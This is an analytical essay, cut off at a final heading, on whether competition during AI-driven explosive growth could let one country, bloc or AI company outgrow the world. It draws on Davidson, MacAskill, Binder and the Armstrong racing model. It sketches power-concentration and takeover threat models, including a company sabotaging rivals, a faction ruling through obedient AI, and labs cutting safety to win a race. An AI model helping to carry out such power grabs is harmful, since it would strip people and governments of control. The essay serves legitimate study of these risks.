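# How competition during AI-driven explosive growth could decide who gains power

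## What explosive growth is and how it could change who holds power

Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most human work, including research, might make economies grow and technology advance many times faster than they do now. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that competition during such a period could influence which actors (states, companies or other groups that can act as one) gain power and how they use it. They worry that fast growth could favour aggression, uncooperativeness or recklessness.

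The passage takes up a few paragraphs in a long paper from the research organisation Forethought, and it offers possibilities without estimates. MacAskill and Moorhouse name these developments:

- In a race to the bottom, whoever takes shortcuts on a dangerous but growth-boosting technology gets ahead, and more careful rivals lower their own standards to keep up.
- Value erosion is the gradual loss of things people care about, because actors who give them up (by handing more and more decisions to AI, for instance) compete better.
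- Blackmail technology, such as engineered pathogens, would give most leverage to groups reckless enough to make the threat believable.
- AI-aided strategy would let power-seekers exploit loopholes and play rivals off against one another more skilfully than any team of human advisers.
- AI that helps rivals cooperate would pull the other way, for example through AI negotiators that learn both sides' secrets, settle on a deal and then forget everything except the deal.

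### Growth that feeds on itself

Explosive growth means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. Growth this fast can still have a constant rate. Growth is superexponential when the rate rises over time, making each doubling faster than the last.

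The size of the workforce limits how fast an economy can grow today. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but not to create more people to run them. Because the workforce hardly grows, each new machine adds less output than the last. AI and robots would lift that limit, because money could then buy labour as readily as it buys machines. The growth rate might then jump, as AI and robot workers would produce more output, which would pay for more AI and robot workers.

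In the simplest model, a stock of fully automated capital K produces output Y = aK each year, and its owners reinvest a share s of that output. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock grows at the rate s × a. For example, a robot factory that produces new equipment equal to its own value every year (a = 1) and reinvests half of that output grows by 50% a year, and a shortage of workers never slows it. If research keeps raising a, the growth rate rises too, and growth becomes superexponential.

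An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots, factories and power plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even months. They think there is plenty of room for this growth, since humanity uses energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They concede that today's general-purpose robots have very poor dexterity.

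An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI once AI does most AI research. It can begin with better software alone, so MacAskill and Moorhouse place it before the industrial explosion, which would later supply it with more chips and electricity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term only for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. They study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

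Much of the literature models the process with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the capability of AI. When r = 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows how much of this result comes from treating progress as continuous. In practice, each model helps to build its successor, and each round takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit in before any given date, so capability stays finite however large the gain per round. Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity. If monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and the pattern continues, A follows e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date.

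Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through phases. At first, human researchers would drive ordinary exponential growth. As AI took over, each round of improvement would take less time, and growth would become superexponential. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would return to an exponential, much faster than the first, and eventually level off. The argument about power needs only a period of very fast growth, not infinite growth. Ord notes that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

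### Selection and changes of conduct

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "races to the bottom" for two different processes. The first is a selection effect, a change in who holds power because actors with some trait grow or survive better. For example, a town might have two taxi firms, one that services its cars every month and one that waits until they break down, saves money and buys new cars faster. After some years the careless firm runs most of the taxis, so the typical taxi is badly maintained even though neither owner has changed how he runs his firm. The second process is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, where competition leads actors to change their conduct. This happens if the careful owner sees his share shrinking and starts to skip services too.

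Selection is slow at ordinary growth rates because a small advantage matters little until output has doubled many times. Explosive growth would fit those doublings into a few years. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how authoritarian states could build up industry faster than democracies by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules. A race to the bottom, by contrast, can start without any growth, as soon as a careful actor expects to fall behind. That may happen years before explosive growth begins, or even if it never does.

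The remedies also differ. Two taxi owners who both regret skipping maintenance can agree to stop, provided each can check on the other. But selection could still favour a firm that had always skipped maintenance and was content to, unless the agreement bound that firm too. Selection might also favour the careful firm, if its rival loses more cars to breakdowns than it can buy with the savings.

### How likely the premise is

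The case for fast growth rests on how much faster AI research effort could grow than human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the population of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI and human research effort are roughly equal, almost all further growth in total research effort comes from AI.

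They then estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to rise 600-fold over the ten years, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI research does not accelerate itself, research effort still rises ten-million-fold. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, and that there is a roughly even chance that AI's work on its own software would produce accelerating progress. Their argument is about technology and does not by itself show that economic output would surge too, because mathematics and software can advance quickly while factories and power plants grow at their old pace.

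Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, have tried to work out whether the software loop is already strong enough. They multiply three quantities:

- the long-run return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort;
- the gain in research effort from a more capable model;
- the gain in capability from better algorithms.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the return to research, the gain in capability and the gain in research effort is above 1. The paper puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It puts the gain in capability at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. A model one index point better must therefore make AI research more than about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5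 ≈ 0.15).

The evidence so far suggests a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

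Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and changing one input can reverse the result. The yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate. They also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, which puts the improvement at tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Using that figure and keeping everything else the same lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the fourfold gain is very probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean a return of only 2% to 4% per point. The safest conclusion is that nobody yet knows whether AI research has reached the threshold, though the return per point has probably been rising.

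There is plenty of evidence that AI does a growing part of AI research, though most of it comes from the companies themselves. In evidence collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions made during AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for in-house coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. However, code and computing are inputs, so they are little guide to how much sooner results arrive. The models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems.

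Bottlenecks are the most serious reason to doubt that growth will be explosive. Suppose that training a model takes two steps of equal cost and AI makes one of them free. Training then costs half as much, but the cost falls no further until something improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts of this kind. Experiments could be the bottleneck. By one estimate, they took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024, and AI researchers need chips for experiments just as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not determine its speed, and that abundant AI labour would design far better experiments and learn more from old data. The point about averages holds for technology as a whole, where mathematics can advance much faster than medicine,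 but it applies less well to a single chain of production, since a robot needs every one of its parts.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers, and an AI workforce would also face these diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this in their model and still project a century of progress in a decade, but only because they expect AI research effort to grow enormously.

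Most economists are sceptical of growth anywhere near 30% a year, and AI adoption so far has given them little reason to change their minds. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. Politics may slow growth further. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. Growth could still jump later, because a self-reinforcing process looks small for most of its course. But the case for explosive growth rests on models and on trends inside AI companies, with almost no support from output data.

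Part of the argument about power would apply even if world output never took off. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, a narrow acceleration in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, is more likely than a broad one. They warn that even a modest gap in technical skill between firms could then become a large gap in power. One company could pull far ahead of the rest while the world economy kept growing at 3%.

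### How risk specialists rate competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states rush to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

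If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average saw a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate fell to 7%. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from the concentration of power in a few hands at 18%, falling to 11% with the same countermeasures. The panel seems to have thought competition easier to curb than the concentration of power it could produce, although Saeri and colleagues caution that their study design cannot show why some risks fell further than others.

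These numbers are probably too high. Many of the participants put themselves forward, each rated only the risks in their own field, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. When every participant chose three top worries from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. The definition also covers only half of what MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. It is about actors who cut corners because they are racing, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether those who cut the most corners would end up with the most power.

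## How a lead in AI could become a dominant share of the world economy

If one economy grew faster than all the others for long enough, it would eventually produce nearly all of the world's output. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The winning country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and he doesn't consider whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

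No country or company is close to having a dominant share of the world economy now. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Davidson asks whether this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI here means AI that can do people's mental and physical work at a competitive cost.

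### How growth rates change shares

Let s be an actor's share of world output and g the growth rate of its economy. The share then changes at the rate

ds/dt = s × (g − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average growth rate of all actors, weighted by their shares. For example, if a country with a 25% share grows at 10% a year while everyone else grows at 4%, the weighted average is 5.5%, and the country gains about 1.1 percentage points of world output a year. If everyone grows at the same rate, shares stay fixed, whether that rate is 3% or 300%. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it will stay eight times the size for as long as both grow equally fast.

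Explosive growth concentrates output only if some economies grow faster than others, which they might do by reinvesting more. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder finds that its physical output could double about every year at the maximum rate, and about every 20 months if it reinvested only half of what it produced. If two such economies started at the same size, and one grew at the maximum rate while the other reinvested half its output, the first would be four times as large after five years, because it would have doubled five times and the other three times. At annual growth rates of 3% and 1.8%, which are in the same proportion, that gap would take almost 120 years to open.

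### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Davidson's main argument does not need countries to behave differently. He thinks that growth could become superexponential after AGI, and he illustrates this with a hyperbolic path:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two economies that start with outputs of 60 and 40, with k = 0.001 a year and no trade or copying between them.

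| Years | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 600% | 118 | 12% | 98% |

The follower's output almost triples in 16.5 years, which is good by any ordinary standard, but it still loses nearly all of its share. Most of the change comes at the end, with the leader gaining nine percentage points in the first ten years and twelve in the last year and a half.

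Two months later, the leader's output in this model would be infinite. That is impossible, but Davidson shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on infinite output. Suppose one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both are moving along the same growth path. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the leader is 14 years ahead, and it stays 14 years ahead because the follower takes just as long to grow from one level of output to the next. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times the follower's.

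In general, if the leader is L years ahead and output doubles every d years, the leader's output is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. The same lead in time can therefore mean very different things:

| Leader's head start | Time for output to double | Leader's output relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 23 years | 1.5 times |
| 14 years | 2 years | 128 times |
| 2 years | 1 year | 4 times |
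| 6 months | 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1 month | 64 times |

Binder uses a two-year lead and a one-year doubling time to show why a head start would matter for military production. His estimate assumes no new technology, so growth in his model is exponential once automation is complete. The leader would gain a fourfold advantage during its two years alone, and the ratio would stay at four once its rival was growing at the same pace.

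The gap keeps widening only if being larger makes an economy grow faster. A country with twice as many robot factories produces twice as much new equipment, but its existing stock is also twice as large, so it grows at the same rate. A larger economy can grow faster if it improves its technology faster, because it can pay for more research and use each discovery in more factories. The hyperbolic argument therefore depends on discoveries staying in the country that makes them.

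Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* extends the argument to military power. In it, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having double a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have recently taken roughly 30 years to double, so a country with twice the output of another on the same growth path would be about 30 years ahead. But this holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. The US economy is three doublings larger than Britain's mostly because the United States has more people, and British technology is not 90 years behind. Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between wealth and control. The US economy is roughly fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate terms to Russia.

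### Trade and the need for more than half of world output

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that the model treats each country as a separate economy. Countries trade, so the economy that matters is the whole trading bloc. If the United States, with 25% of world output, cut itself off in the hope of outgrowing everyone else, the countries producing the other 75% could keep trading among themselves and, as the larger bloc, would outgrow the United States.

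Davidson replies that the argument still works for a country or bloc with more than half of world output. It could refuse to trade with the rest of the world and still pull ahead, or it might only need to threaten this to get terms that preserved its lead. A country with a quarter of world output could not make that threat credibly, since isolation would shrink its share towards zero. He adds that a century of trading has not brought the United States a majority of world output.

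He uses the Industrial Revolution to argue that a single country could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, an eightfold increase. The ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If AI raised US output eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and the United States would produce a little over 70% of the total. China's ratio is now 1 to 4, so the same increase would bring it to 8 to 4, or two-thirds of the total.

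The analogy with Britain is loose. Britain took four centuries to reach a twelfth of world output, even with the greatest industrial lead in history. An economy that small can multiply its share with little effect on the rest of the world. The United States' share is already large, so it could multiply only if nearly all of the world's growth happened there.

To raise its output eightfold relative to everyone else's, a country would need three extra doublings, or a three-year head start if output doubles every year. Passing half of world output would take only about 1.6 extra doublings. However, Binder expects the early doublings to be slow, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In his simulation, total output takes several years to double for the first time, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.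 A country with a lead of a year or two might lose it before its factories had doubled once.

A more conventional model gives a much smaller share. In the most dramatic AI scenario in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026), capital's share of income rises ten times faster than it has recently. The United States ends up with 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China with 16.9%. The US share hardly differs from today's, even though capital in the model flows to wherever technology is best and the United States keeps a technological edge over China all century. The scenario assumes faster automation. Reaching 70% would require something much closer to growth that speeds up with an economy's size, or a long period in which only one country has the technology.

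A bloc might not need either. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. That comes to 50.5%, so on these figures the bloc would lose its majority if any one member left.

His second objection is that no country, and probably no bloc, can make everything it needs. Chip production depends on specialised firms in many countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, and a country that lost access to ASML's machines would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would do great economic damage. He imagines output falling by two-thirds everywhere, which would still leave the leader with more than half of the total. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually and accept somewhat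 slower growth for a while, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a better deal.

This reply's weak point is its assumption that both sides would suffer equally. If a break cut the leader's output to a third and everyone else's to a half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become 20 to 20. Which side would suffer more depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace, and total output is a poor guide to that.

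### How quickly technology would spread

Followers can copy some of a leader's technology by buying its products and taking them apart, hiring its engineers, reading its papers or stealing its secrets. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century, largely by adopting technology that already existed. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to his argument, and he is unsure whether the argument holds despite it.

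AI advances have spread quickly so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from US companies. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also collect its outputs and train their own models on them.

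A simple equation from *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) shows what is in dispute. If F is the level of technology at the frontier and B is the level in a follower country, then, with the paper's symbols simplified,

dB/dt = ρT × (F − B)

where ρ is the speed of diffusion and T stands for the follower's openness to trade and investment or its ability to absorb new technology. Each year the follower closes a fraction ρT of the gap. If the frontier advances at a steady rate g, the follower eventually settles at ρT/(ρT + g) of the frontier level.

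Suppose that ρT, the follower's copying rate, is 10% a year. When the frontier advances at 2% a year, the follower settles at 83% of the leader's level. When the frontier advances at 30% a year, the follower settles at 25% with the same copying rate. But if AI also makes copying fifteen times faster, the follower returns to 83%. So how far the follower falls behind depends on whether AI speeds up copying as much as invention.

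Davidson broadly expects new technology to spread from the leading country to others. A country with capable AI can use it to copy technology, which should be easier than inventing it because the copier starts with clues, such as a finished product. He also expects trade to spread technology, even without copying. If the United States leads in AI, it will have a vast supply of mental labour, which is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials. Most of those are in other countries, so US companies would compete to sell to them. For example, American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in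 AI.

The American government could forbid such sales, but US companies would lose much of their revenue and perhaps their customers, who could turn to Chinese AI instead. Each sale benefits the seller, while the whole country bears the resulting loss of national advantage. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block deals that both buyer and seller wanted, make its own citizens poorer in the short run and exclude friendly democracies. Davidson sees two situations in which this might happen. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI to run the government and control trade. Or the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries together, building on their existing export controls on AI chips.

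A US company with a monopoly could sell abroad and still bring most of the gains home by charging high prices, and over time American owners might buy up factories elsewhere. Competition between AI companies would leave more for German firms, and the German government could tax production on its territory. So the robots could be located in one country, owned by people in another and taxed by a third, and a single figure for national output would not show this.

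Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that little technology would spread in time to matter, because leaks, espionage and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If a leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary progress, and a product that took a rival months to copy would be obsolete before the copy was ready. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because AI systems in a data centre would hold them and no human employee would know enough to leak them. Kokotajlo thinks that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a big enough head start, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its supplies. The rule that a country must start with half of world output would not hold in his scenario, because the small country has technology that nobody else can use.

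Kokotajlo pictured the rivals as people trying to understand the products of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human), while Davidson assumed that they would have powerful AI of their own. Davidson accepted that AI six months behind the frontier might be too weak to help much in the middle of an intelligence explosion. But he expects software progress to level off eventually. Rivals would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could catch up during the industrial explosion if it still had years to go. Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap, and he doubts that a leader would do nothing while its rivals caught up.

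Binder's figures support Davidson on this point, because a rival six months behind would have time to catch up if the first doubling took several years. But Binder assumes existing production methods, and Kokotajlo argues that superintelligent AI would find much better ones. He thinks there is a 5% to 50% chance that such AI could develop microscopic self-copying machines, or something equally powerful, in under three months. Nobody has evidence about how fast that kind of AI could build things. If it needed years, as people do, a short lead would mostly disappear, but the lead could be decisive if it needed only months.

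### Late adopters and catch-up growth

Economists have better evidence on how long technology takes to reach poor countries. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses it to estimate what a delay would cost them if AI greatly accelerated growth. The grant-making organisation's model divides the economy into tasks, each done by people or by machines:

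Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

K is the stock of machines, L is the workforce (earlier, L stood for a lead in time) and f is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Growth speeds up as f rises, because output depends less on a workforce that hardly grows. In the central scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow at 18% a year, which is well short of explosive growth. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

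Although the delay never gets longer, the income gap widens while automation is speeding up growth in the leading countries, because they grow faster than countries still at an earlier stage. Once every country has automated, growth rates are equal again and the gap stops widening. By then, 25 years after the start, average income in the late-adopting countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. A rough calculation gives a similar result, since an economy that grows at 18% for ten years ends up more than four times larger than it would have been at 2%.

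Low- and middle-income countries outside China have 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200. They produce about $23 trillion a year, or a fifth of world output. If they would otherwise have kept that share, falling behind the rest of the world by a factor of five would reduce it to about 5%.

Wages are one reason for the delay. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, an employer in Seattle who uses it to replace a worker on $65,000 saves $15,000, but an employer in Lilongwe who replaces a worker on $2,000 loses $48,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans for machinery and have less reliable electricity. In Coefficient Giving's technical note, the falling cost of machines produces both the takeoff and the delay, because each task is automated when machines can do it for less money than people, and this happens later where wages are low. If the cost of machines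 halves every three years and a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times the leader's, the country will automate about ten years later.

Historical evidence supports a delay of about this length. Coefficient Giving uses results from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and mobile phones and personal computers six to eight years after. New technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner than they once did, but the gap in how much rich and poor countries use them has been growing. Smartphones, which are much easier to buy than automated factories, took about 15 years to reach half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa.

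Whether the fivefold gap lasts depends on why growth is fast. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap becomes permanent. If the AI boost fades, late adopters keep growing quickly for some years after the leaders have slowed down, and the gap closes. Poor countries might also grow faster than the leaders, as they often have in the past, but Coefficient Giving thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, rather than from expensive machines that somebody has to pay for.

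Poor countries might also stop catching up with rich ones because robots could make their cheap labour less valuable to investors. Workers there are now plentiful and machines are scarce, so an extra machine can be very productive, which attracts investment. If robots could do all the work, machines would no longer need local workers, and cheap labour would no longer draw investors. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) predicts that advanced robotics and AI will break a related mechanism, which has kept capital accumulation alone from increasing inequality. In a Forethought podcast, Trammell also discusses why catch-up growth could end.

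The Coefficient Giving model may still underestimate how far poor countries would fall behind. It assumes that every country eventually automates as fully as the leaders, but many have still not finished adopting electricity. However, it also assumes that robots can do most physical work. If they can't, poor countries with young populations could specialise in the work that machines do badly, and the gap would be much smaller.

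None of this makes it likely that one rich country would outgrow the others. China already has many robots and the factories to use them, and Coefficient Giving leaves it out of the group that falls behind. At 18% growth, a rival one year behind the leader would have an economy only 15% smaller. If output doubled every year, the rival's economy would be half the size of the leader's. That is a serious disadvantage, but the rival would still produce a third of their combined output.

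### Whether the winners would turn on one another

Davidson's last objection is that the winners could later try to outgrow each other. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc, because they could be left out of a later one.

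Davidson gives four reasons why people might go ahead anyway. They might simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that would unite them against outsiders and give no smaller group a reason to break away. AI might let them make promises they could not later break. And if the winner were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from splitting off. He finds the points about ideology and government most persuasive.

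A single country would first have to produce more than half of world output, which none has done. A bloc of the United States and its allies already produces that much, but it has no common government to hold it together. The other members would have to trust that the United States, which produces half of the bloc's output, would not later cut them off.

### Whether one company could outgrow the world

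Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a temporary monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its rivals, and keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging other companies. Since AI would soon do far more mental work than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental labour.

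Hadshar notes that about half of world output, or some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and she thinks that automating mental work alone might eventually earn the company tens of trillions. But the company would also need factories, machines and power plants, and the rest of the world already owns about $400 trillion of physical capital. Davidson gets that figure by multiplying annual world output of about $100 trillion by four, a typical ratio of capital to output. Even a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not buy enough capital to overtake the rest of the world.

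The company would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival ends its monopoly. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then, more than everyone else combined. But he estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years to match the rest of the world's $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. After nine months it would have less than $2 trillion, under half a percent of the world's capital. Once its rivals could grow equally fast, its share would stop rising.

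Davidson later revised this. He had assumed that the race to build physical capital would start when AGI arrived, but he now thinks it makes more sense to start from the end of the intelligence explosion, when AI would be much more capable and robots could double faster. That makes the company's chances better than he first thought. Replying to a reader's comment, he described what might be the most plausible case, in which the company has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double every month at first and then faster. To pass $400 trillion in six months, the company would need nearly eleven doublings, or one every 17 days. Davidson said he would still bet against the company succeeding.

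A company has some advantages over a country. It can decide centrally which products to sell and which to keep for itself, so its technology would be less likely to spread. It also would not need to start with half of world output if nobody else had comparable AI during the race.

Suppliers could still slow the leading AI company down or take some of its profits. To expand chip production quickly, the company would need chipmaking machines from ASML, which would take years to replace. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could get around such firms by buying them, hiring away their staff or outbidding them for parts. Davidson expects this to take months, which the company could not spare unless it had found a way to keep its monopoly for years.

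The company would also need its government not to intervene. A firm building more industrial capacity than whole countries could use it to make weapons, so, as Davidson says, the government would have very strong national security reasons to step in. The company could lobby, fight in court and make officials depend on its services, and a slow government might act too late. But the expansion would be hard to hide, since it would require land, electricity and huge amounts of raw materials. A government that took control of the company would also gain its AI and factories, and could then try to outgrow the rest of the world.

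## Why rivals in a race take more risk than they would alone

If even a short lead in AI could turn into lasting power, rivals have a reason to accept more danger to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

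A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it has nobody to beat. In a two-team example, capability ranges from 0 to 1 (µ = 1), a rival's win is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 wins 59.5% of the time, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and the cuts continue until both are at 0.5. A team that then went down to 0.4 would win more often, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to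 0.24. Both teams choosing 0.5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own safety level. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both chose complete safety.

The same reasoning works for any number of teams n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams grows. If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

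Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
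| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity means less risk in every column. More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

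Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. These teams cannot see how close the race is, so a narrow gap gives them no reason to take less care. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. At e = 1 its safety level equals its lead in capability, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by taking less care. A lead of 0.2 therefore means an 80% chance of disaster.

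The danger also depends on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is close to zero, cutting corners decides the race, and in the only equilibrium teams take almost no precautions. When µ is 2, two hostile teams that know nothing about either team's capabilities both choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues have no estimate of µ for AI, so their percentages are useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts. They suggest steering research towards methods where shortcuts save little time, building trust between teams and encouraging teams to merge.

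In this model, if any team causes a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Teams still take the risk because losing to a rival is bad too.

### What makes three AI companies hurry

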